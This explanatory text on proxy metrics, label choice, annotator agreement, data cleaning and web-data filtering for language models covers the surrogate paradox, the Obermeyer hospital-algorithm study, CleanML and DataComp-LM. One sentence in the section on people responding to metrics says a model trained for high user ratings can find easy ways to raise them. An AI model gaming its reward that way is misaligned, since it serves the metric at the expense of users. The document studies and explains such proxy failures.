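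Breaking results down by group reveals such a pattern only if the team recorded the right groups before the test. No amount of data can show how the intervention affects each person, because nobody experiences both versions at once. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* that this problem remains even with randomisation, which shows how outcomes are distributed under each treatment but not which outcomes would have belonged to the same person. They therefore value a surrogate by the worst case compatible with the data, and some surrogates are close to worthless by that measure.

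### Three conditions that exclude the paradox

Parast, Cai and Tian (2024) set out three conditions that together rule out the paradox, and *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) restates them. S⁰ and Y⁰ are the proxy and outcome under the old version, and S¹ and Y¹ are the proxy and outcome under the new one, with higher values better.

- Monotonicity: P(Yᵃ > y | Sᵃ = s) increases with s, for each version a. Under either version, people with higher proxy values have outcomes at least as good as people with lower ones.
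- Dominance: P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s. Whatever threshold one picks, at least as large a share of people exceed it under the new version.
- Non-negative residual effect: P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s. Among people with the same proxy value, those on the new version do at least as well.

To see why these suffice, write F₀(s) and F₁(s) for the chance of an outcome better than y, given a proxy value of s, under the old and new versions. Then

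P(Y¹ > y) = E[F₁(S¹)] ≥ E[F₀(S¹)] ≥ E[F₀(S⁰)] = P(Y⁰ > y)

The step from F₁ to F₀ uses the residual effect. The step from S¹ to S⁰ uses both dominance and monotonicity, since moving people up the proxy scale cannot make outcomes worse if outcomes improve as the proxy rises. The argument needs monotonicity only for the old version, which helps because that is the version with past data.

| Condition | Data needed | When a team can check it |
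|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity (old version) | Proxy and outcome under the old version | Before the test, from existing logs |
| Dominance | Proxy under both versions | During the test |
| Non-negative residual effect | Proxy and outcome under both versions | After the outcomes arrive, or in an earlier experiment that recorded them |

Dominance is a much stricter condition than a rise in the mean, and the new home page would not have met it. Everyone watched for more than 20 minutes a day under the old page, but only 90% did under the new one. A team could see this without waiting for cancellations by comparing the full distributions of use instead of their averages.

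Passing the two checks available early, monotonicity and dominance, does not guarantee a better outcome. In the heart-rhythm illustration, patients with a normal rhythm survive more often both with and without the drug, and the drug raises the share who have one from 31% to 93%, so both checks pass. But the residual effect is very bad. Among patients with an abnormal rhythm, 97% survive without the drug and about 10% with it. The drug has no direct effect in this example, but it changes the group with an abnormal rhythm from almost entirely robust patients to 90% fragile ones. A bad residual effect can therefore come from a hidden common cause as well as from a direct effect, so finding no plausible side effect does not establish that the residual-effect condition holds.

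For proxies and outcomes that are simply good or bad, Yin and colleagues derive a different criterion. It assumes that the intervention acts only through the proxy, and it requires the average causal effect of the proxy on the outcome, γ, to be large enough:

γ > the smaller of (2p₁₁ + p₀₀) and (q₀ + p₁₁)

Here p₁₁ is the share of people under the old version for whom both proxy and outcome are good, p₀₀ is the share for whom both are bad, and q₀ is the share under the new version whose proxy is bad. In the heart-rhythm illustration, γ is 0.30 but would have to exceed 0.37, so the criterion correctly does not rule out harm. Yin and colleagues also prove that whenever the criterion is not met, some process that harms people could have produced the same data. They call the criterion testable because it involves only observed data. That seems generous, since γ has to come from an earlier study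 that established how changing the proxy affects the outcome, and few teams have such a study.

Hsiao and colleagues developed statistical tests for the three conditions of Parast and colleagues, and R-universe's *SurrogateParadoxTest* page describes software that runs them. Hsiao and colleagues note that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a failed test does not mean that the intervention is harmful. Passing the tests in an earlier experiment guards against harm in a new one only if the relation between proxy and outcome has stayed the same, which they consider unlikely. They therefore propose estimating how much that relation would have to change for the predicted benefit to become a harm. Their method generates many relations close to the one observed earlier, applies each to the new proxy data, and counts how often the implied effect on the outcome is negative. If small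 changes often give a negative effect, the proxy is a poor basis for a launch. The result depends on which relations the analyst counts as close.

### When people respond to the metric

A common reason the relation between proxy and outcome changes is that people see the proxy and act on it, sometimes with no intent to game it. Buyse and colleagues describe doctors who give breast-cancer patients more aggressive drugs after surgery if the first treatment did not clear the tumour. If those drugs work, a first treatment that clears fewer tumours may lead to the same survival as one that clears more, because more of its patients get the aggressive drugs. The doctors are right to do this, but it makes tumour clearance a weaker surrogate for survival.

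Something similar may have happened with advanced bowel cancer. When patients had few options after their first treatment failed, that treatment's effect on the time until the disease progressed predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to the growing number of effective treatments that doctors can give once they see the disease progress. The earlier estimate came from only 1,744 patients, but the two confidence intervals do not overlap.

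Incentives change when people gain from a higher score, such as when a platform starts paying video makers by minutes watched. Suppose a video maker has ten hours a week. An hour of research adds one unit of value for viewers and one minute to average viewing time, while an hour of padding and cliffhangers adds three minutes and no value. Before the payment scheme, the maker spends eight hours on research and two on padding, which adds 14 minutes and 8 units of value. Afterwards, the maker moves six hours from research to padding, which adds 26 minutes and 2 units of value.

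If an hour of padding had added only half a minute, the same payment would have drawn the maker towards research, and viewers would have benefited. The effect on the outcome depends on whether the easiest way to raise the metric also improves the outcome. The old correlation is weak evidence of this, because few people had looked for the easiest way before there was a reward for finding it. A model trained to earn high user ratings can similarly find easy ways to raise them, without any intent.

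An ordinary A/B test is bad at detecting this kind of response. If the platform tries a ranking by minutes watched on 1% of its users, video makers have almost no reason to change what they produce, so the test measures the new ranking on the old videos. After a full launch, they start padding their videos, but those videos reach everyone, including any users kept on the old ranking for comparison. Both groups get worse videos, so comparing them may show no harm.

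## Choosing the target and collecting labels

Video makers pad their videos if a platform chooses to pay them by the minute. A machine-learning team makes a similar choice when it picks the *label*, the quantity its model will learn to predict. The team often settles for a quantity it has already recorded.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so the hospitals use commercial software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the largest of these tools and found that it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

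Ideally, places in the programme would go to the patients who would benefit most, but estimating that benefit requires comparing how a patient would fare with and without the programme. The hospitals instead assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. The developer then measured sickness by medical spending, which insurers already record, and trained the software to predict each patient's future costs.

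Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

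The software did not use race as an input. The gap came from using cost as the label, because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper suggests several reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination, and lower trust in the health system. A more accurate model of cost would have reproduced the gap.

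To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label between models, and tested them on patients held out of training.

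| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last. The models' predictive performance differs by about four percentage points, so someone comparing them on that measure might reasonably pick any of them. Even the last model's share is well below the simulation's 46.5%, because the simulation forces equal illness at the threshold, while a new label only gives the model something better to predict.

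The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without changing the inputs or the training method.

These experiments show that a different label selects sicker people, but not that those people gained more from the programme. The number of chronic conditions a person has is still a proxy for how much they would benefit. Someone with five well-controlled illnesses may need a nurse less than someone with two uncontrolled ones. Choosing cost as the label also had some justification, since saving money was one of the programme's aims.

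Doctors made the final enrolment decisions, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

*"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes two other cases in which the label was the problem. Amazon built a hiring tool using managers' hiring decisions as the labels, so it learned the managers' preferences, including their bias against women, even though it was not given applicants' gender. Another team claimed to have trained a classifier to recognise criminals by their faces. The team used police mugshots for the criminals and photos from professional networking profiles for the non-criminals, and critics argued that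 the classifier had mostly learned to detect smiles. Held-out data would not have exposed either problem, as with any badly chosen target.

The comparison in the table is a simple precaution that other teams could copy. A team with two or three plausible labels can train the same model on each and compare which cases each version ranks highest. If those cases differ greatly, the choice of label matters, even if the accuracy figures are close.

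### Agreement between annotators

Often there is no recorded quantity to predict, so people have to supply the labels. Geiger and colleagues describe the usual good practice. A team writes a labelling scheme with examples, trains its annotators, has several of them label the same items independently, measures how often they agree, and settles disagreements by vote or discussion.

If trained annotators often disagree, the instructions may be unclear or the items may be hard. Agreement stops being a useful sign of these problems once a manager sets a target for it, as in the earlier example of a guideline to mark doubtful comments as harmless.

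Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, use simulations to argue that agreement between annotators does not limit how well a model can perform. The belief that it does is a common reason for pursuing agreement, but simple arithmetic supports the paper's argument. Suppose two annotators each give the right yes-or-no label 80% of the time, independently of each other. They are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A model that always gave the right label would agree with each of them 80% of the time.

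Suppose a team has 1,000 posts to label as harmful or harmless. Of these, 800 are clear, and 60 of the clear ones are harmful. The other 200 are ambiguous, and 40 of those are harmful. Annotators label every clear post correctly but do no better than a coin toss on the ambiguous ones. Two annotators will therefore agree on all the clear posts and half of the ambiguous ones, or 90% overall. The table shows what happens if the manager intervenes.

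| Policy for ambiguous posts | Pairwise agreement | Accuracy | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 90% | 90% | 80 of 100 | 80 |
| Mark all as harmless | 100% | 96% | 60 of 100 | 0 |
| Mark all as harmful | 100% | 84% | 100 of 100 | 160 |
| Discard | 100% | 100% | 60 of the 60 left | 0 |

Marking every ambiguous post harmless improves both agreement and accuracy. The annotators catch 60 harmful posts instead of 80, but they also wrongly flag 80 fewer harmless posts. The rule therefore does more harm than good only if missing a harmful post is more than four times as bad as flagging a harmless one. That is probably the case for threats of violence but not for mild rudeness.

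The opposite rule also produces perfect agreement, so the team cannot use agreement to choose between them. Correcting for chance doesn't change this, because Cohen's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) rises from 0.63 to 1 under either rule.

The harmless rule also hides from the model's users which posts are ambiguous. If the training labels for ambiguous posts are coin tosses, the model will tend to score those posts near 50%, and the team can send them to a moderator. If the labels follow the rule, the model will score them near zero, the same as clearly harmless posts.

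Discarding the ambiguous posts removes 40% of the harmful posts from the data, although this option looks best in the table. Users will keep writing ambiguous posts after launch. If the team draws its test set from the same cleaned data, the test will not include any of these posts.

A manager can also raise agreement by removing annotators who often dissent. This is sensible if those annotators are clicking at random. But suppose four of five annotators mark every ambiguous post harmless, while the fifth, who belongs to the group the posts insult, correctly identifies all 40 harmful ones. Average agreement between pairs is 98.4%, and removing the fifth annotator raises it to 100%. If the team uses majority votes, none of its labels change, but it loses the only evidence that 40 of them are wrong.

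Overall agreement may be high simply because most items are easy. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which annotators labelled 24,000 tweets for hate speech, with an agreement score of 92%. A majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but only 1.3% were unanimously labelled that way. At least one annotator therefore disagreed on about three-quarters of the tweets that the majority called hate speech.

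### A filter that raised agreement

Discarding items is sometimes justified because some labels are wrong. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) create test data for language models that grade AI customer-service agents. They have an agent handle the same request twice under different instructions, for example to be warm and then to be cold, and label the transcript produced under the better instructions as the better one. Some of these labels are wrong because agents do not always behave as instructed. Two small language models therefore compare the transcripts in turn, and the pair stays in the dataset only if both prefer the one labelled better.

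To check the result, Chang and colleagues asked people to judge 150 of the original pairs, with three votes per pair. The intended label matched the majority vote in 73.3% of the pairs, and in 84.6% of the 104 pairs that passed both filters.

Chang and colleagues argue that the filters did not simply keep the easy pairs, because the annotators were no more certain about the pairs that passed. On a scale from 0 (a guess) to 2 (certain), mean confidence was 1.49 for all 150 pairs and 1.51 for the 104 that remained. Confidence is a weak guide to difficulty, since people can be certain and wrong, but the study's figures for agreement between annotators are better evidence. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), rose only from 0.35 to 0.38 after filtering, and it should have risen much more if the remaining pairs had been much easier.

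So most of the improvement probably came from removing wrong labels. If we treat the majority vote as correct, we can work out from the published counts that the filters removed 24 of the 40 wrong labels, but also 22 of the 110 correct ones. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first filter, since eight of the ten pairs removed by the second had correct labels.

Of the pairs comparing how friendly the agents were, 84% passed both filters, compared with only 52% of the pairs comparing how clearly they communicated. Chang and colleagues made up most of the shortfall by generating new transcripts, so their final set of 1,000 pairs still includes many about clarity. But two small models could already detect the intended difference in every pair in that set. A grading model might do well on these pairs and badly on pairs with subtler differences, and neither the confidence ratings nor alpha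 would reveal this.

### Majority labels and individual judgement

Like many labelling projects, the PADMÉ study treats the majority vote of a few people as the correct answer. This works well for a question such as whether a photograph contains a cat, but less well for whether a comment is offensive, because people may disagree about that without anyone having made a mistake.

Suppose five people label each comment. They all agree on half of the comments and split three to two on the rest. A classifier that always matches the majority scores 100% against the majority labels, but it agrees with individual labelers only 80% of the time on average, because it disagrees with two of the five on half of the comments.

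Gordon and colleagues measure this difference in real datasets. They first separate opinion from carelessness, because people misclick, misread, and sometimes answer the same question differently on another day. They define a person's *primary label* for an item as the one they would give most often if asked many times. To estimate how often people depart from their primary labels, they use items the same person labelled more than once, or a statistical approximation if there are no repeats. They then compare each of the classifier's predictions with each annotator's estimated primary label.

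On a well-known benchmark of toxic comments, models reportedly reach an ROC AUC of 0.95. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gordon and colleagues calculate that even a perfect predictor of the majority label would score only 0.73 against individual opinions. For classic tasks such as object recognition, scoring against individual opinions changes the result little.

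A better model could not do much when users disagree about a comment, because the platform has to either remove it or leave it up, and either decision will leave some of them dissatisfied. The adjusted score is most useful before launch, because a team can learn from it that many users will object to the system however well it performs on majority labels.

Whether 0.73 is the more relevant figure depends on the outcome the team wants. If it wants users to feel that moderation is fair, individual opinions matter and the majority score is misleading. If it is enforcing a written policy, some dissenters may not have understood the policy, and a trained reviewer's judgement may be a better standard. In medical imaging, the patient either has the disease or does not. Radiologists' opinions can't settle which, whether taken individually or by majority, so the team needs a biopsy or a follow-up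 appointment.

The adjustment also depends on annotators being free to disagree. Gordon and colleagues warn that trying aggressively to resolve disagreement during labelling could make their method less accurate. If annotators had followed the rule of marking every ambiguous post harmless, their labels would have shown no disagreement to adjust for.

### Refining the instructions for a model that labels

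Many teams now use a language model to label data, while a person writes the instructions (the *prompt*), reads some of the results and revises the prompt. To tell whether these revisions improve the labels overall, the team needs *reference labels*, which are trusted human labels for a sample of items. Revising feels like progress even without them, because each revision fixes a mistake the person has just seen.

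In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) studied what happens when people write prompts without hand-labelled data to check the results against. Twenty people, nearly all of them graduate students who already used language models, wrote prompts to get GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale as they would themselves. Each participant revised the prompt at least four times, looking each time at 10 or 50 tweets that GPT-4o had labelled. They labelled 50 tweets by hand only at the end, and the researchers used these labels to score every version of the prompt.

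After four revisions, average accuracy had risen from 54.2% to 55.3%. It had improved for nine participants, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. He and colleagues call the process unreliable and at times counterproductive. That it is unreliable is well supported, but that it is at times counterproductive is harder to establish from these numbers. With 50 tweets, a single tweet changes a participant's accuracy by two percentage points, and a split of nine to ten is about what one would expect if the revisions made no difference.

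Some participants also saw the model's explanations for its labels. Their final hand labels agreed with each other more than the other participants' did (average kappa 0.33 versus 0.19). But accuracy improved for only two of these eight participants, compared with seven of the twelve who saw no explanations. He and colleagues suggest that the explanations led people to adopt the model's view instead of correcting it. If so, showing explanations is another way to raise agreement without improving the labels.

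The evidence for this is weak, however. The groups were small, and two participants who turned the explanations off were counted with those who never had them. Participants who saw explanations were also more accurate before they had seen any, at 59% compared with 51%, so some of their later decline may just be regression to the mean.

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) used GPT-4 to repeat 27 yes-or-no labelling tasks from recently published social science articles, and had human labels for reference throughout. The data were in password-protected archives, so the labels were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. For each task, they gave GPT-4 the original instructions, compared its labels with the human ones on 250 texts, revised the prompt based on the errors, and tested the revised prompt on 1,000 other texts.

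| | *Prompting in the Dark* | *Keeping Humans in the Loop* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One five-point sentiment task | 27 yes-or-no tasks |
| Who wrote the prompts | 20 study participants | The researchers |
| Reference labels during revision | None | 250 per task |
| Final check | 50 tweets labelled by the participant | 1,000 texts with existing human labels |
| Effect of revising | 9 better, 10 worse, 1 unchanged | Modest gains on most tasks |

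Even with reference labels, revision brought only modest gains. The real improvement was probably smaller, because Pangakis and Wolken measured the gains on the same 250 texts whose errors had guided the revisions. The two studies also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much the reference labels helped with revision.

The labels were more clearly useful for finding the tasks on which GPT-4 failed. Across the 27 tasks, its median accuracy was 85%, and its median F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.71. But F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. On nine tasks, GPT-4 either missed more than half of the true cases or was wrong about more than half of the cases it flagged. Results varied widely even between tasks that used the same texts, so a team could not have assumed that success on one task would carry over to the next. Both studies used older models,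 and current ones would probably make fewer errors, but a team would still need reference labels to find them.

A model's agreement with itself is a partial substitute. Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text at least five times with some randomness. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time for about 85% of the texts, and was considerably more accurate on those than on the rest. They use this consistency to decide which texts a person should check, but reject it as a measure of quality because a model can make the same mistake every time.

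Reference labels are also safest when they come from the people who will rely on them, labelling before they see the model's answers. The tweets in the study by He and colleagues already had published sentiment labels, but the participants' own labels barely agreed with them (average kappa 0.11). If a participant had refined a prompt against the published labels, accuracy might have risen while the results moved further from what that participant wanted.

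## Cleaning and filtering the training data

A record with a correct label may still have a blank field or an impossible value, or duplicate another record. Teams usually track progress on these faults by the number of errors found, the share of repairs that restore the true value, or the share of rows with no blanks. These measures describe the table, and a team can raise them without improving the model trained on it. The share of complete rows is the easiest to raise, because it reaches 100% if someone either deletes every row with a blank or fills every blank with the column's average.

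### Why a cleaner table may not give a better model

Errors in the labels may not change the model's predictions. Suppose a clerk recorded 5% of yes-or-no labels wrongly, at random. Among cases whose true chance of being a yes is p, the share recorded as yes is 0.05 + 0.9p. That share is above one half exactly when p is, so a model with plenty of data will make the same predictions with or without the errors. If the clerk instead recorded 5% of the yeses as noes and made no other mistakes, the share is 0.95p, and predictions change only where p is between 50% and about 53%. Wrong labels do more damage when there is little data, because the model can't average them out.

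Wrong labels in the test set also distort the score. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 86% against labels with 5% random errors. Correcting those labels raises its score by four points, even though its predictions stay the same.

Repairing data can also do harm. *BoostClean* (Krishnan, Franklin and colleagues, 2017) describes a company that ranks sales leads using data typed in by salespeople, such as the client's number of employees. Salespeople who don't know the number may leave a blank, or type "none" or "-999". A data scientist who fills the blanks with the average may overlook the "-999" codes, which the model then reads as numbers. If 90 clients have 50 employees on average and another 10 have the code, the column's average is about −55. Filling the blanks with that average completes the column, but records each of those companies as having −55 employees.

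Filling in blanks with an average, even a sensible one, can remove information. Krishnan and colleagues describe an extreme case where a field is blank for every lead in one class and no others, so filling it in removes the best predictor in the table. Whether to keep the blanks depends on why they are there. If salespeople look up the number of employees only once a deal is going well, every new lead starts out blank, and a model that has learned from the blanks will rate them all as unlikely to buy.

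The benefit of cleaning may also disappear once the model is in use. If a team repairs its training records by hand but gives the model new records without repairing them, those records will contain values unlike any in the training data. Krishnan and colleagues therefore apply the same detection and repair steps to training data and new data. For records too damaged to repair, their system can bypass the model and return the most common answer.

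### How often cleaning helped in CleanML

Li, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *CleanML*, tested how often cleaning improves a classifier, using 14 real datasets, five types of error and seven standard algorithms. For each combination of dataset, cleaning method and algorithm, they split the data at random 20 times and measured performance with and without cleaning. They counted an effect only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

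| Type of error | What the cleaning did | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Filled blanks instead of deleting the rows | 143 | 80 | 71 |
| Outliers | Replaced extreme values | 176 | 339 | 45 |
| Wrong labels | Changed labels that a tool judged wrong | 85 | 70 | 27 |
| Inconsistencies | Merged different spellings of one value | 7 | 49 | 0 |
| Duplicates | Deleted all but one copy | 12 | 75 | 25 |
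| All | | 423 | 613 | 168 |

Cleaning helped in about a third of the 1,204 comparisons, made no clear difference in half, and did harm in 14%. The comparisons reuse the same 14 datasets, and results varied greatly between them, so these shares are not the odds for a new dataset. For example, filling in missing values beat deleting the rows that contained them in 42 of 49 comparisons on a census dataset, but on a dataset of baby products it was better in 28 and worse in 21.

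In the comparisons on missing values, neither version of the training data had any blanks left, so a team could not have used the share of complete rows to choose between them. The sophistication of the method was not a useful guide either. HoloClean, which infers each missing value from the rest of the table, did better than deletion in 16 comparisons and worse in 14. The simpler method of filling in the median for numbers and the most common value for categories did better than deletion in 27 and worse in 2.

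The number of errors found was just as unreliable. ZeroER flagged more records as duplicates than the other tool, a simple check for repeated identifiers, but many were not duplicates, and deleting them threw away useful data. ZeroER improved the model in 3 comparisons and made it worse in 19, while the simple check improved it in 9 and made it worse in 6. Two of the three outlier detectors flagged many more values than the third. One of these two, based on the spread of the middle half of the data, improved the model in 99 comparisons and made it worse in 5. The other, isolation forest, improved it in 57 and made it worse in 32.

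The result for wrong labels looks better than it is. Half of those comparisons tested the same model before and after the tool changed the *test* labels, and the score rose in 68 of these 91 cases. When the researchers cleaned the training labels instead, the model improved in 17 cases, got worse in 20 and showed no clear change in 54. They had also created most of the errors by flipping 5% of labels at random. On the one dataset with naturally occurring wrong labels, which was about clothing, the tool helped in 3 comparisons and did harm in 9. Labels corrected by people produced a better model there than the tool's labels did, so the problem was the automatic repair.

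Li and colleagues compared models trained on clean and dirty data but tested both only on cleaned data. This test suits a company that will clean every new record in the same way, but one whose new records stay dirty needs a test on dirty records.

The algorithm usually mattered less than the dataset. In one exception, replacing the outliers in brain-wave recordings raised a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy from 82.1% to 95.6%, but AdaBoost's only from 71.1% to 71.5%. Nearest-neighbour methods depend on distances between records, which a single extreme value can distort.

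A sensible response is to judge a cleaning method by its effect on the model. In CleanML, when both the algorithm and the cleaning method were chosen by their performance on validation data, cleaning outliers no longer did harm in any of 8 cases, but deleting duplicates still did in 3 of 8. *BoostClean* automates this approach by trying combinations of detectors and repairs and keeping those that improve predictions on trusted labels. In tests on 12 datasets, it was up to 9 percentage points more accurate than the best simpler alternative. A team that tries enough combinations can overfit the validation data, but performance on that data is still a better guide than the number of repairs. The CleanML figures come from older algorithms for tabular data, so they are weak evidence about how modern neural networks respond to cleaning.

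### Partly cleaned data

Cleaning a large table by hand can take weeks, and someone will probably want to train a model before it is finished. Mixing repaired and unrepaired records can be worse than repairing none. Suppose a clinic's machines add 20 points to every blood pressure reading. Healthy patients actually average 120 and ill patients 130, so the records show 140 and 150. A model trained on these records correctly learns that ill patients have higher readings, and it will work for new patients as long as the clinic keeps the same machines.

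If staff correct the ill patients' files first, because those files get the most attention, the ill patients will average 130 while the healthy ones still average 140. The model will then learn that high blood pressure is a sign of health, even though every correction was accurate and the table contains fewer errors. Correcting a random half of all the files instead would lower both averages by about 10 and preserve the original gap, although the mix of corrected and uncorrected readings would make the gap harder to detect.

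One way to use partly cleaned data is to clean it while training the model, as a system called ActiveClean does. In each round, the system samples some records, a person cleans them, and the system uses them to estimate how to adjust the model (Lee, Alzamil and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Data Cleaning Methods for Improved Machine Learning Model Performance*). ActiveClean works only for models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, where small steps that reduce the loss lead to the best solution. The user must also decide when to stop, and Lee and colleagues list the lack of a good stopping signal as an open problem. Accuracy on a small set of fully cleaned records, measured after each round, would be a more direct signal than the number of errors left.

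### Choosing web pages for a language model

For language models, cleaning mostly means choosing which web pages to keep. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a testbed for comparing ways of choosing them. Participants select from the same pool of 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and use the same training code, so differences between the finished models should come from the data. The main measure, CORE, averages scores on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

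The team wanted to know whether filters that match human judgements of quality produce better models. Sixteen AI graduate students and professors rated 499 randomly chosen pages as good or bad for training. They worked from written guidelines, a list of the tasks on which the models would be tested, and examples such as a noodle recipe (good) and the contact details of a telephone prayer line (bad). Three people rated each page, and the majority vote became its label. Average agreement between annotators was 71%.

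The researchers used ROC AUC, the chance that a filter scores a good page above a bad one, to compare each filter with these labels. AskLLM, which asks a language model whether a page would be helpful, agreed best with the annotators, at about 82%. But the model trained on its selection had a CORE score of only about 28.5. Models trained on the selections of several simple fastText classifiers, which judge a page by its words and word pairs, scored above 31. The best and worst fastText classifiers both had a ROC AUC of about 73%, so agreement with the annotators did not distinguish them.

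Individual tasks showed no consistent pattern either. Filters that agreed more with the annotators did somewhat better on one question-answering test and worse on another. Agreement explained less than 30% of the variation on each test.

The experiment did not include a model trained on pages that people had picked, so it tests whether agreement with people is a good way to rank filters, not whether human selection works. The three annotators also agreed on only 281 of the 499 pages and split two to one on the rest, though restricting the comparison to the 281 still showed no clear relationship. The filters kept only about the top 15% of pages, which would be about 75 of the 499, whereas ROC AUC measures ranking across all of them. A filter can therefore score well by separating bad pages from mediocre ones, even though a strict filter would discard both.

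The researchers also had little computing time to repeat runs. They treat a one-point CORE difference between two other datasets as normal variation. By that standard, the gap of about 2.5 points between AskLLM and the better classifiers is probably real. AskLLM's advantage over the same pool without a model-based filter (28.6 against 27.5) is less certain.

### Why good pages may make a poor dataset

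Li, Fang and colleagues suggest that people may choose pages that are too similar to each other. They did not test this, but it is plausible, because an annotator sees one page at a time and the value of a page depends on what else is in the dataset. For example, a model trained on many clear recipes would probably learn less from another one than from its first page about plumbing, even if that page was untidy.

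*No Second Run* (2026), an account of training a 30-billion-parameter model, describes a similar case. When the developers asked an early version to recommend somewhere for dinner, the model ignored the question and began a multiple-choice exercise headed "Does this sentence make sense?" AI agents traced the behaviour to a collection of synthetic questions, a great many of which used that format. Any one of those questions might pass a quality check, but their number caused the problem. The developers found the fault by reading the model's output and then searching 1,053 data subsets for the source. People decided what to investigate and which fixes to approve.

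A source's reputation is also a poor guide to how useful it is for training. *DataComp-LM* trained fastText classifiers on different examples of "good" text and used each to filter data for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's CORE score was 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were a mixture of instructions for chatbots and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. In another test, replacing a third of the training data with respected sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers raised the scores for three weaker web datasets by 1.4 to 2.2 points, but lowered the score for *DataComp-LM*'s own well-filtered dataset by 1.2.

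Removing repeated text raises a similar problem, because repetition is sometimes useful. The team's deduplication tool skipped lines shorter than a set minimum. Lowering that minimum from 13 tokens to 5 barely changed CORE, which went from 45.3 to 44.5. But accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 44.3% to 32.5%, where guessing gives 25%. The team's explanation is that the stricter setting deletes many useful short lines that appear on many pages, such as "1 stick of butter" in a recipe. The two runs also differed in how the researchers divided up the data. In a smaller pair of runs without that difference, the stricter setting again left CORE almost unchanged and lowered MMLU, though only by 2.4 points.

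A different method of finding near-duplicates would have removed 85% of the documents in the team's final dataset, but the models trained on that dataset did well. The number of duplicates left is therefore not very informative unless there is reason to think they do harm.

### When annotation-based filtering helped

The JQL project, described in *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025), got good results from human ratings. Fifteen trained annotators rated the educational value of 511 documents from 0 to 5, with three ratings for each document. A majority agreed on the score for 78.5% of the documents. The researchers translated the documents into 35 languages and picked the three language models whose rankings best matched the human ones. Those models rated millions of pages, and the researchers used the ratings to train small, fast scoring models that could filter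 the whole collection.

They kept a page only if all three scoring models ranked it highly enough. They then trained 2-billion-parameter language models in 13 languages to compare the selected pages with FineWeb2, a dataset filtered by hand-written rules.

| Cut-off for each scoring model | Amount of text compared with FineWeb2 | Average benchmark result compared with FineWeb2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the 60th percentile | 4.8% more | 4.3% better |
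| Above the 70th percentile | 15.8% less | 6.7% better |

The result for the looser cut-off is more convincing, because that cut-off kept more text than the rules did and still gave better models. The benchmark score here is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, which changes more smoothly than accuracy.

This result conflicts less with the *DataComp-LM* experiment than it may seem to. Ali and colleagues compared their filter with a set of rules. In *DataComp-LM*, AskLLM also beat its rule-based starting point, by about 4% in relative terms. The surprising result there came from comparing model-based filters with each other. Ali and colleagues did not test whether a scoring model that agreed more closely with people would have selected better data.

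The two groups of annotators also had different jobs. Those in *DataComp-LM* had to predict what would help a language model, which few people have experience of doing. Those in JQL applied a scale for educational value that earlier work had already used to build good training data. The researchers used these ratings to find out which models could apply the scale correctly, so the project never relied on the annotators' intuition about training. Even so, some annotators in a pilot misunderstood the written guidelines until the researchers added a training session.

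### Filtering out toxic text

Developers may also remove pages because they do not want the model to imitate them. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), as part of a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They scored documents from the web dataset C4 with the Perspective API, a tool that estimates how likely a text is to contain insults, threats or obscenity, and removed those that scored above various thresholds.

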